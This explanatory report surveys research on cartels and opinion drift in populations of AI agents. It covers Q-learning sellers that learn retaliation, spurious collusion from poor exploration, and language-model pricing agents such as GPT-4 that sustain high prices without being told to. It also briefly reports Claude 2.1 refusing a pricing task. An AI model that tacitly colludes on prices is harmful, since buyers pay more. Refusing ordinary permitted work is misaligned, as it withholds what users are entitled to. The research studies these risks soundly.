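# Cartels and ideological drift in populations of interacting AI agents

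## What counts as a cartel, and what counts as drift, among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, holds beliefs or estimates of value, and acts on them by setting a price, trading or voting. Firms have used software to set prices for years. A study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Firms have also begun to set prices with agents built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

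When many such agents interact, they may keep prices high as a cartel would, at the expense of buyers. Their opinions may also shift together in a direction that nobody chose, and their votes may change as a result.

### The common set-up

Simulations of cartels and drift run much the same loop. Each agent first receives signals about the world. Some signals are private, and others are shared, meaning that several agents receive the same information and so their errors are not independent. If ten sellers read the same wrong sales forecast, they will all err in the same direction, whereas errors from ten separate forecasts would partly cancel. The agent then updates its beliefs or value estimates and acts by posting a price, placing a bet or voting on a proposal. It sees the result, and the next round begins.

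Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formalise this loop for groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They add a network that fixes which agents may message which others, and a last stage in which agents adapt their behaviour to the rewards they have received. In the formal model, agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so each new observation shifts the probability an agent gives to each possible state of the world. Language models only approximate this, by reasoning over the text in their context.

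In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers simultaneously choose among 15 possible prices, collect their profits, and see both prices before choosing again. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studies opinions instead. Each of 32 language-model agents receives a persona and a question, such as whether mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy. Each agent votes, writes a short message with one supporting reason, reads the messages of the agents connected to it, and votes again, for eight rounds. Profit gives the sellers a reason to prefer high prices. The agents in the political discussions receive no score, so any shared shift in their opinions has to come from the models, the personas and the messages.

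### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. A pricing agent may charge the price its rival charged last period, a rule known as tit-for-tat. An opinion agent may move part of the way toward the average view of its neighbours. These agents do not learn new rules, so the group's behaviour follows from the rule, the starting positions and the network.

Other agents learn by trial and error. Q-learning, the method in much of the pricing literature, keeps a table with one number for every combination of a situation *s* and an action *a*. The number Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run value of taking that action in that situation. After each period the program revises the entry it has just used:

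new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 180, the seller earns 10, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 200. The new estimate is 0.85 × 180 + 0.15 × (10 + 190), or 183. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it also tries actions at random, less often over time. The baseline table of Calvano and colleagues has 3,375 entries, and the program revises them one at a time, so learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

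Language-model agents act on a prompt and on whatever memory the designer provides. Fish and colleagues tell theirs in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit, but not how. The agent sees past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. The prompt does not mention that the rival is a computer program, and the two agents can communicate only through their prices. In a typical run the model itself does not change, and anything it learns is stored in the text it reads each period. Language-model agents are not always distinct from agents that learn by trial and error, though. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also train small language models on the profits they earn, which changes the models themselves.

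### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and cartels

A market with two sellers and two prices is enough to define the economic terms. Each cell gives seller A's profit for one period, then seller B's.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A charges the low price | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 15 by undercutting and 10 by matching. If B charges the low price, A earns 6 by matching and 2 by staying high. So A earns more this period by charging the low price whatever B does, and the same holds for B. This makes the low price the competitive price, also called the Nash price, at which no seller can earn more this period by changing its own price alone. The high price is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Together they earn 20 when both charge the high price, 17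 when one undercuts, and 12 when both charge the low price.

When sellers interact repeatedly, rivals can respond to undercutting. A seller that undercuts gains 5 today, but if its rival responds with the low price, the seller then earns at most 6 a period instead of 10 for as long as the response lasts. Enforcement is a response by rivals that makes defecting unprofitable. Whether a response does so depends on its length and on the discount factor. A cartel is a group that restrains competition among its members and punishes those who defect.

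Collusion is explicit when the members communicate about their joint strategy, and tacit when they sustain cartel behaviour without a communicated agreement. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) gives the example of two firms that independently decide to answer any price cut with a larger, temporary cut of their own. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, so coordination without communication is generally lawful. The algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have fitted that definition.

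Researchers disagree about whether the definition of collusion should include enforcement. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who holds that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. Fish and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the broad sense, and quotes the argument that high prices harm buyers whatever strategy lies behind them.

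That argument is right about the harm, but it doesn't establish whether the agents formed a cartel. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms raised prices by restricting output. They restricted it even more when they had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to the future. Firms without memory cannot punish rivals for what they did earlier, so a failure to learn the best strategy is the more likely explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes another way prices can stay high without punishment. In work by Banchio and Mantegazza, agents that learn side by side make correlated errors in their estimates, and those errors keep prices up. As Tran and Yu argue, a cartel with enforcement calls for a different remedy than prices that stay high because agents misread their market.

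Even the strict definition has stronger and weaker versions. In the theory of repeated games, a threat is credible only if carrying it out is the best choice for the firm that makes it. Tran and Yu use a weaker standard, which counts any response that makes a price cut unprofitable as enforcement, even a mechanical rule that copies the rival's last price. Their standard is easier to test on a program, but it still requires more than a reaction to a price cut. In their pricing game, a seller that considers only its current-period profit lowers its price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit that a rival cuts, because a lower price is then its best reply.

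### The price index

Studies with different currencies and costs need a common yardstick. The price index places an observed price between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1):

index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

In the game that Calvano and colleagues introduced to this literature and later studies reuse, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. An observed price of 1.81 is therefore about 0.76 of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price (0.34 / 0.45).

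A profit index works the same way with profits in place of prices, and the two indexes can diverge. One session that Tran and Yu ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 settled at a price index of 0.75. The sellers earned 1.47 times the competitive profit, close to the 1.51 times that other agents earned when told to hold the monopoly price. Another GPT-5.2 session settled at a price index of 2.40, far above the monopoly price, and the sellers earned only 0.61 times the competitive profit. Prices that high hurt sellers as well as buyers, so no cartel would choose them.

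Neither index measures enforcement, and some published definitions include conditions that the experiments don't test. Huang and colleagues define tacit collusion as joint profits above the competitive level combined with responses that deter deviation. In their experiment, which has three sellers with costs of 10, they count a run as collusive if prices rise over ten rounds or if the transaction price stays at 15 or more. These criteria measure prices but don't show how the other sellers would have responded to undercutting.

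### Drift, extremisation, polarisation and blocs

Opinions range from −1 (full disagreement with a statement) to +1 (full agreement), with 0 meaning no leaning. El and colleagues sample each agent's vote five times per round and average the votes, which gives six possible positions. They track the group's net opinion, *n*, which is the average position. They also track its conviction, *c*, the average of the squared positions, which is high when agents hold strong views on either side. Dispersion, the standard deviation of opinions across the population at one time, is the square root of *c* − *n*².

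Drift occurs when a population's average opinion moves in one direction without new evidence to justify it. Extremisation occurs when opinions move toward the ends of the scale. Polarisation occurs when the population divides into opposed camps. Each can occur without the other two, as in these groups of four agents, none of which receives new evidence.

| Before | After | Average | Average distance from 0 | Dispersion | Change |
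|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.4 | 0.22 to 0.22 | Drift |
| −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.22 to 0.67 | Extremisation |
| −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | −0.6, −0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 to 0 | 0.6 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 0.60 | Polarisation |

Dispersion falls while the two camps form, because the outermost agents move inward to join their neighbours. A single summary number can therefore hide a split that is obvious from the list of opinions. El and colleagues classify a group as polarised when its average is near zero and its conviction is high, but conviction also falls in the polarisation example, from 0.45 to 0.36. They set their thresholds so that each category contains the same number of observations, so their percentages are more informative about how groups change from round to round than about how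 many groups are polarised in absolute terms.

Consensus means the agents hold nearly the same position, so dispersion is close to zero. Four agents at 0.1 meet this definition, even though they barely hold a view. El and colleagues call that state indifference and reserve "consensus" for strong shared opinions.

The condition about evidence in the definition of drift also separates drift from learning. On mathematics problems, the groups in this experiment moved toward the correct answer more often than away from it, which is learning. On political statements, which have no answer key, majorities shifted from left to right more often than from right to left.

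A bloc is a set of agents whose votes or bets coincide far more often than independent judgement would produce, whether or not they agreed to it. How often independent agents agree depends on how often each votes yes. Five that each vote yes half the time will be unanimous on about 6 percent of proposals, but five that each vote yes nine times in ten will be unanimous on 59 percent. Sixty unanimous votes in a hundred would therefore be strong evidence of a bloc in the first group but normal in the second. A bloc is not necessarily a cartel. Agents that read the same misleading briefing may vote together every time, although none of them would lose anything by voting differently.

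### Why study the two together

Cartels and drift are both properties of a group, so testing one agent alone does not show them. A test of a lone seller, for example, can't show whether it would punish a rival. In a study of opinions, El and colleagues tried to predict each agent's next position from only its persona and the question. For three of the four language models, the predictions were close to chance. When the neighbours' views were included, accuracy rose to between 75 and 86 percent, on a measure where chance is 50. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites related experiments in which populations of language-model agents developed a collective bias that the members did not show in isolation.

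The choice of model still matters a great deal. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in a market without communication and called collusion "a property of the model". All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72 to 79 percent of the monopoly rent, while all-DeepSeek markets captured 24 percent. But Lee had to put four copies of a model in one market to see this. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from, and those that included Claude were less collusive.

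Both outcomes can also arise without instructions to produce them. Fish and colleagues never suggested in their prompts that agents avoid competition, although small changes in wording did affect prices. El and colleagues did not ask their agents to shift to the right.

Research on cartels and research on drift come from separate fields. Work on pricing agents grew out of the economics of competition and uses its benchmarks for price and profit. Work on opinions draws on sociology and statistical physics. El and colleagues, for example, adapt a model that physicists developed for magnets. Few studies measure both outcomes. Huang and colleagues come close, since their 15 scenarios include a market with three sellers and a deliberation in which the majority sways the decision. But they ran these as separate experiments with different tasks and roles, so the results cannot show whether a population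 whose opinions drift is also more likely to keep its prices high.

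## How can simple learning algorithms arrive at cartel prices?

Retaliation can hold a cartel together only if its members care enough about future profits, and how much they must care depends on the payoffs. Simulations can test whether programs that learn by trial and error reach such an arrangement on their own, but economists disagree about how to interpret the results.

### When retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable

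In the two-price market described earlier, each seller earns 10 when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts, and then charges the low price forever. Economists call this rule a grim trigger.

A seller that never undercuts earns 10 in every period. Each period of delay multiplies a profit by the discount factor δ, so the whole stream is worth

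10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns 15 once and 6 in every later period, which is worth 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ). The cartel holds if

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so the discount factor must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the high price | Value of undercutting | Better choice |
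|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 21 | Undercut |
| 5/9 | 22.5 | 22.5 | Either |
| 0.60 | 25 | 24 | Keep the high price |
| 0.95 | 200 | 129 | Keep the high price |

The 5 in this fraction is the one-time gain from undercutting (15 − 10). The 9 is the difference between what a seller earns in the period when it undercuts and what it earns in a period of retaliation (15 − 6). A larger gain from undercutting raises the threshold, and harsher retaliation lowers it. The threat of retaliation is also credible, because a seller's best reply to a rival's low price is to charge the low price too.

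Patient sellers can sustain a cartel even if they return to the high price after a short price war. Each period of the war costs the undercutter 4, so one period can't outweigh a gain of 5. Two periods can if 4δ + 4δ² is at least 5, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.72.

Two sellers that charge the low price in every period are also in equilibrium, at any discount factor, so a cartel is not guaranteed to form.

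### How a Q-learning seller can discover retaliation

In this example, a seller uses the Q-learning formula given earlier, with the same learning rate (0.15) and discount factor (0.95), and its table distinguishes situations by last period's prices. Both sellers charged the high price last period. The seller's table values charging the high price again at 200, the discounted value of earning 10 every period forever, and undercutting at 210. The seller therefore undercuts and earns 15.

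Suppose the rival responds with the low price from then on, and the seller has already learned that this situation is worth 6 / (1 − 0.95), or 120. The new estimate for undercutting is

0.85 × 210 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 120) = 178.5 + 19.35 = 197.85

The estimate for undercutting is now below 200, so the seller goes back to the high price the next time it is in this situation. It does so only because one number in its table has fallen below another; it has no concept of a cartel or a threat. If the rival had ignored the price cut, the next situation would still have been worth at least 200, so the estimate for undercutting would have stayed above 209 and the seller would have undercut again.

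The example depends on a rival that already retaliates. In practice both sellers start out ignorant and learn at the same time. Under certain conditions Q-learning finds the best policy in an environment that stays the same, but here each seller keeps changing the other's environment as it experiments and learns. No general theorem guarantees that two such sellers will settle on stable policies, so researchers have to run the programs to find out.

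### What the simulated sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues gave their two sellers slightly different products, so that undercutting attracts many of the rival's customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to make. Seller 1's share of potential customers depends on both prices:

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. A seller's profit is its share multiplied by the difference between its price and its cost. Each seller earns about 0.22 a period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

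The sellers used a discount factor of 0.95. In period *t*, they chose at random with probability e^(−β*t*). In the experiment that the study examines most closely, β was 0.000004, so about two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent after a million. Random choices alone updated each entry in the table about 20 times.

Calvano and colleagues varied β and the learning rate over a grid of 10,000 combinations and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed, in any situation, for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 to several million periods. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid, and 0.85 in the experiment they examined closely. In 28 percent of sessions both sellers ended on the same constant price, and in 37 percent each ended on a different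 constant price. In the rest, prices moved in cycles.

High profits could still come from a mistake in learning rather than collusion, so the study also tested sellers for which a cartel could not work. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35 care too little about the future for retaliation to deter them, since a grim trigger requires about 0.4 in this game. Their profit index was 0.16, and the coarse list of 15 prices could account for as much as 0.12 of that. These results are expected if punishment keeps prices high. Contrary to the theory, profits rose again slightly as the discount factor fell further toward zero. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount factor also changes how quickly new information replaces old.

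### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for retaliation more directly. They let two pricing programs finish learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on.

Among sessions in which the sellers settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78. When one seller was forced to cut its price from that level, the rival cut its own by about 13 percent the next period, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.32 a period when both charge 1.78. A seller that cuts to 1.58 earns about 0.35 that period. One period later both prices are near 1.55 and it earns about 0.25, so the first period of retaliation alone costs it more than twice what it gained from the cut.

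In most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods and prices returned to their old level. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3 to 4 percent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. None of the sellers learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues' explanation is that sellers that experiment will sooner or later undercut by accident, and a grim trigger would then keep both at low prices.

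They give two more reasons for calling the response a punishment. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just returning to their resting level. Profits were also higher at the settings where retaliation was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76, though this doesn't establish that retaliation caused the higher profits.

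They also found that in 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible situations, including those in which both sellers had changed their prices. This could mean that the cooperation was robust enough to survive any accident. It could also mean that prices would have returned after any disturbance, in which case their return after a price cut is weak evidence of what the response is for.

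### High prices without any punishment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learning agents that cannot punish because they have no memory of past play. Each agent keeps one value estimate for each action.

The agents play an investment game with the same structure as the two-price market. Each has $2 and decides whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, and the two agents split it equally. When *g* is 1.8, each ends with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Keeping the money is better for the individual whatever the other agent does, just as the low price is in the market.

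In simulations where the agents chose at random in 10 percent of periods, they learned to keep their money when *g* was low. When *g* was high, they invested most of the time, with occasional lapses. Banchio and Mantegazza explain the cycle as follows:

1. While both agents invest, each one's estimate for investing reflects a partner that also invests, so it stays high.
2. Now and then an agent experiments with keeping its money and earns 3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises until it overtakes the estimate for investing.
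3. The agent starts to keep its money regularly. Investing now pays its partner badly, so the partner soon does the same, and both earn 2.
4. Each agent updates its estimate for keeping almost every period, so that estimate falls quickly. It rarely tries investing, so its estimate for investing still reflects the earlier period when both invested.
5. Investing looks better again, and both return to it.

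The cycle works because the agents learn about their two actions at different speeds. An agent that chooses at random in 10 percent of periods takes its preferred action 95 percent of the time, so it updates its estimate of that action's payoff 19 times as often as its estimate of the other's. The agents experiment independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their errors coincide. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

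They also derive when it can occur. In a continuous-time approximation where both agents start with the same estimates, investing can persist only if the share of periods with random choices is below

1 − √((2 − *g*) / *g*)

The threshold is 0.18 at *g* = 1.2 and 0.67 at *g* = 1.8. Above it, the agents always end up keeping their money, while below it the outcome depends on their starting estimates. If they end up cooperating, they invest at least half the time.

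*Algorithmic collusion* describes a related problem that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in pricing games. They studied sellers that had no memory and sellers that cared only about current profit. Because the products were identical, the only equilibrium in both cases was to price at cost, but the sellers settled on prices well above cost.

Their remedy was to update the actions a seller did not choose as well as the one it did. In the two-price market, when both sellers charge the high price, each records the 10 it earned and the 15 it would have earned by charging the low price. If its rival charges the low price instead, a seller charging the high price records the 2 it earned and the 6 it would have earned at the low price. The low price earns 4 or 5 more in every period, so a seller without memory soon learns to charge it. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, this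 change brought prices down to the competitive level for sellers that maximized only current profit. But working out what a different price would have earned requires some knowledge of demand, which an ordinary Q-learning program doesn't have.

Abada and Lambin (2023) also blame poor exploration. According to *Learning to Charge More*, they conclude that apparent collusion between Q-learning programs comes from incomplete experiments, not from sophisticated strategy. A later paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov has the phrase "collusion by mistake" in its title. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reviews a similar result for a different class of learning programs. Those programs didn't settle on high prices at full computing capacity, but they could when their capacity to explore was limited, even though they stored too little information to carry out a threat.

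*Learning to Charge More* proves that, for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices, prices can lock in once experiments stop. It also derives a minimum probability that high prices will emerge. In the two-price market, suppose experiments end when a seller values the high price at 200 and the low price at 190. Each period, the seller charges the high price, earns 10 and updates its estimate to 10 + 0.95 × 200, which is still 200. It never tries the low price again, so that estimate stays at 190 even if the rival would not respond to a price cut.

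Programs that don't use Q-learning can make a similar mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on revenue management systems, which airlines and hotels use to set prices. Some of these systems ignore competitors when they estimate demand. They can then underestimate how many customers a higher price would drive away, and so they price too high.

### The reply of 2023

*Algorithmic collusion* (2023), by the same four economists as the 2020 study, accepts that learning programs can settle on high prices by mistake. It calls such prices "spurious" collusion and reserves "genuine" collusion for high prices that rewards and punishments sustain. It argues that the economists' own sellers learned the genuine kind, and that whether collusion is genuine or spurious depends on how a program explores.

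Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used optimistic initialisation, which means setting every starting profit estimate far too high. Whatever price a seller tries then earns less than estimated, so the seller lowers its estimate for that price and moves on to another, until the estimates are in line with actual profits. The seller therefore explores without making random choices. In the 2020 study, by contrast, the sellers experimented at random and started from neutral estimates.

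The reply compared the two methods in one market, with identical products, a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulations. Sellers without memory settled on prices well above cost when they started from optimistic estimates. With random experiments, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the four economists gave the sellers 100 possible prices instead of 15, prices under random experiments were almost equal to cost.

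The result was similar when sellers could remember last period's prices but cared almost only about the present. Sellers with optimistic estimates charged high prices, while those that experimented at random charged competitive prices. As the discount factor rose, the sellers that experimented at random raised their prices until they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. These patient sellers retaliated against forced price cuts, but the sellers that had reached high prices through optimistic estimates while lacking memory or concern for the future did not.

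The reply treats the model of Banchio and Mantegazza as a mixture of optimistic estimates and random experiments, and notes that the agents learn not to cooperate if they explore more or start from neutral estimates. Exploring more may be impractical, because when *g* is 1.8 the formula above requires random choices in two thirds of all periods. Neutral starting estimates seem a more realistic way to prevent cooperation.

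The comparison is good evidence that the high prices in the 2020 study were not just the mistake that sellers without memory make. It is weaker evidence that punishment keeps those prices high, because the test covers only single price cuts, and retaliation that makes those unprofitable may leave other deviations profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reproduced the retaliation but calculated that the best possible deviation would raise a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

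In their reply, the four economists also acknowledge a puzzle that Epivent and Lambin raised. The sellers start a price war when a rival raises its price as well as when it cuts it. The economists still count this as genuine collusion because a grim trigger strategy does the same. But a seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more, and the economists leave that question to further research.

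### How much depends on the set-up

Even if the sellers learn to punish, they may do so only under laboratory conditions. With moderate settings, learning in the 2020 study took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. But profits began to rise well before the sellers finished learning, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in simulated markets first.

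An experiment tested how far such training would carry over by pairing sellers with new partners that had learned in other sessions. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The sellers then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original time, though they ended with somewhat lower profits. Training in advance would therefore speed up coordination, but firms could not count on cartel prices from the first day.

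den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, are more sceptical. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also requires competitors to commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and the same list of prices. A firm has little reason to accept those terms, because the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more. In their view, that much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel agreement or write it with collusive intent.

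The 2020 study answers part of this criticism. For example, the profit index was still 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's, so the sellers did not need identical costs. Calvano and colleagues named the diversity of competing algorithms as an open problem, and suggested that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class. In their reply on speed, they cite Frick's work on programs that learn a pricing policy and its value together, which learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. That weakens the objection about time, but it doesn't explain why competing firms would all choose compatible programs.

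### Trading agents and noisy prices

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the question from sellers to traders by training Q-learning agents to trade in a simulated financial market. The agents reached cartel-like profits in two ways. When prices contained little noise, they learned to retaliate against a trader that stopped cooperating, but when prices were very noisy, they gave up aggressive trades too early.

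Tran and Yu use a standard version of such a market, in which two traders know what an asset is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, adding noise. The price moves with the total of all orders, so an informed trader that buys heavily raises the price for both itself and the other informed trader. The two can therefore raise their joint profit by ordering less, as sellers can by charging more. In competitive equilibrium, each orders 0.71 units for every unit of difference between the asset's value and its average value. In a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn 9/8 of the competitive profit.

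The reasoning behind the 5/9 threshold applies here too. If the competitive profit is 1 and the effect of orders on the price is fixed, a cartel member earns 1.125, and a trader that deviates from the cartel in the most profitable way earns about 1.27 until the others respond. If traders could see one another's orders, the threat of permanent retaliation would sustain the cartel at any discount factor of at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

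Traders see the price but not the orders behind it. If prices contain little noise, an unexpected movement shows that a rival has traded aggressively, and the others can retaliate, but if there is a lot of noise, the same movement could be due to chance.

Noise also distorts what each trader learns about its own actions. Suppose the noise orders vary as much as the asset's value does. Deviating from the cartel then adds about 0.14 to a trader's expected profit for a typical asset value, but noise moves the profit from that trade by about 1.6 in either direction. The trader would need more than a hundred trials before the error in its average profit shrank to the size of the gain, but a Q-learning estimate with a learning rate of 0.15 reflects only about the last dozen trials.

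Many traders will therefore try an aggressive order, lose money through bad luck and lower their estimate of its value. They then stop placing that order, so they never learn that the estimate is too low. Overestimates don't last, because a trader that overrates an order keeps placing it and soon learns its true value. Larger orders also have more variable profits, so traders are most likely to underrate the aggressive ones. The traders end up cautious, as members of a cartel would be, although none of them is deterring the others from trading aggressively.

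Tran and Yu observed this in their Q-learning traders. The agents moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but they did not react when one of them deviated, and deviating was profitable. Traders that cared only about the current period, and so had no reason to fear retaliation, traded even less aggressively than a cartel would. The bias disappeared when the traders also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

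The evidence for retaliation in markets with little noise is less settled. When Tran and Yu cut the noise to a tenth, the other trader responded to aggressive trading, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

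## Do language-model agents fix prices without being told to?

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a price. A language model has already been trained on text about price wars and cartels before it sets its first price. Fish and colleagues tested whether such a model would reach high prices quickly and without being told to. They first circulated their results in January 2024, and their latest version, from August 2026, adds a test of a newer model.

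Their sellers could communicate only through prices. In other experiments, agents can message each other and often propose a cartel outright, though they don't always keep to it.

### Two sellers that cannot talk

Fish and colleagues used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, with two sellers, both run by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, each model received its seller's cost, the most any customer would pay, and a record of both sellers' prices and that seller's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods.

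The model has no memory of earlier periods, so each seller also had two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrote every period and read in the next. In a separate test with only one seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept its files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found this price. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to finish two of its three runs, in one case on the grounds that its advice might take advantage of consumers. The original result is therefore about a single model, which the researchers selected for its ability to maximise profit.

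Every seller was instructed to make maximising the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The rest of the instructions came in two versions. The profit wording prohibited actions that undermine profitability. The volume wording allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

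The researchers ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods of each run. On average, prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. With the profit wording, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The table shows the averages for GPT-4 with the volume wording and for a later test of GPT-5.2 with the profit wording. Profits are per seller per period.

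| | Average price | Price index | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 0 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, volume wording | 1.689 | 0.48 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 1 | 33.75 | 1 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Fish and colleagues tested it two months later, again in 21 runs. They conclude that it still colludes, in their broad sense of the word. But it earned less than GPT-4 had with the same wording, and its profit index was well below its price index. The median price was lower than the average (1.72) and the median profit was higher (29.19). One would expect this if a few pairs of sellers charged so much that they drove customers away, which looks more like misjudgement than collusion.

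Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same prompts, files and number of runs. The profit wording again led to higher prices than the volume wording. With the profit wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the volume wording, the average price was below the competitive level. The experiment therefore replicated the effect of the wording, but not the earlier finding that both wordings lead to high prices.

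### Whether the instructions invited high prices

Fish and colleagues regard both wordings as innocuous. A merchant with no wish to collude could write either one, and might ask the model for reassurance first. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

The researchers also tested whether the volume wording worked by informing the sellers that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. When asked whether this was true, GPT-4 answered yes in all 20 trials with either wording. Sellers given the profit wording already had this information, so the difference in prices must come from what the instructions emphasise.

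Still, neither wording is neutral. Telling a seller to avoid anything that undermines profitability gives it a reason not to experiment with low prices, and telling it that low prices sell more gives it a reason to try them. The main experiment had no group that received only the shared part of the instruction, so it can't show what GPT-4 does without either addition.

The prompt's wording mattered even more in an auction. Two GPT-4 bidders competed repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids the full value and earns nothing. Bidders told that lower bids lead to lower payments earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids are more likely to win earned 0.6 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because each version of the prompt had only 12 runs, but a single clause seems to have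 determined whether the bidders earned enough to call it collusion.

### What the sellers wrote about price wars

GPT-4 wrote out its plans before it set a price, and Fish and colleagues searched the plans to find out why its prices were high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of the 239 were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent came from sellers given the profit wording.

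The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determine its prices. To test this, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it set a price again. They did this 3,024 times. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

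This is good evidence that the sellers act on the plans they write, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars kept prices high. Two of the three inserted sentences were instructions to avoid drastic price drops, and the third was an instruction not to undercut constantly. A seller that followed these instructions would have charged more, whatever it expected its competitor to do. Sentences about price wars were also rare, at fewer than 3 in 1,000.

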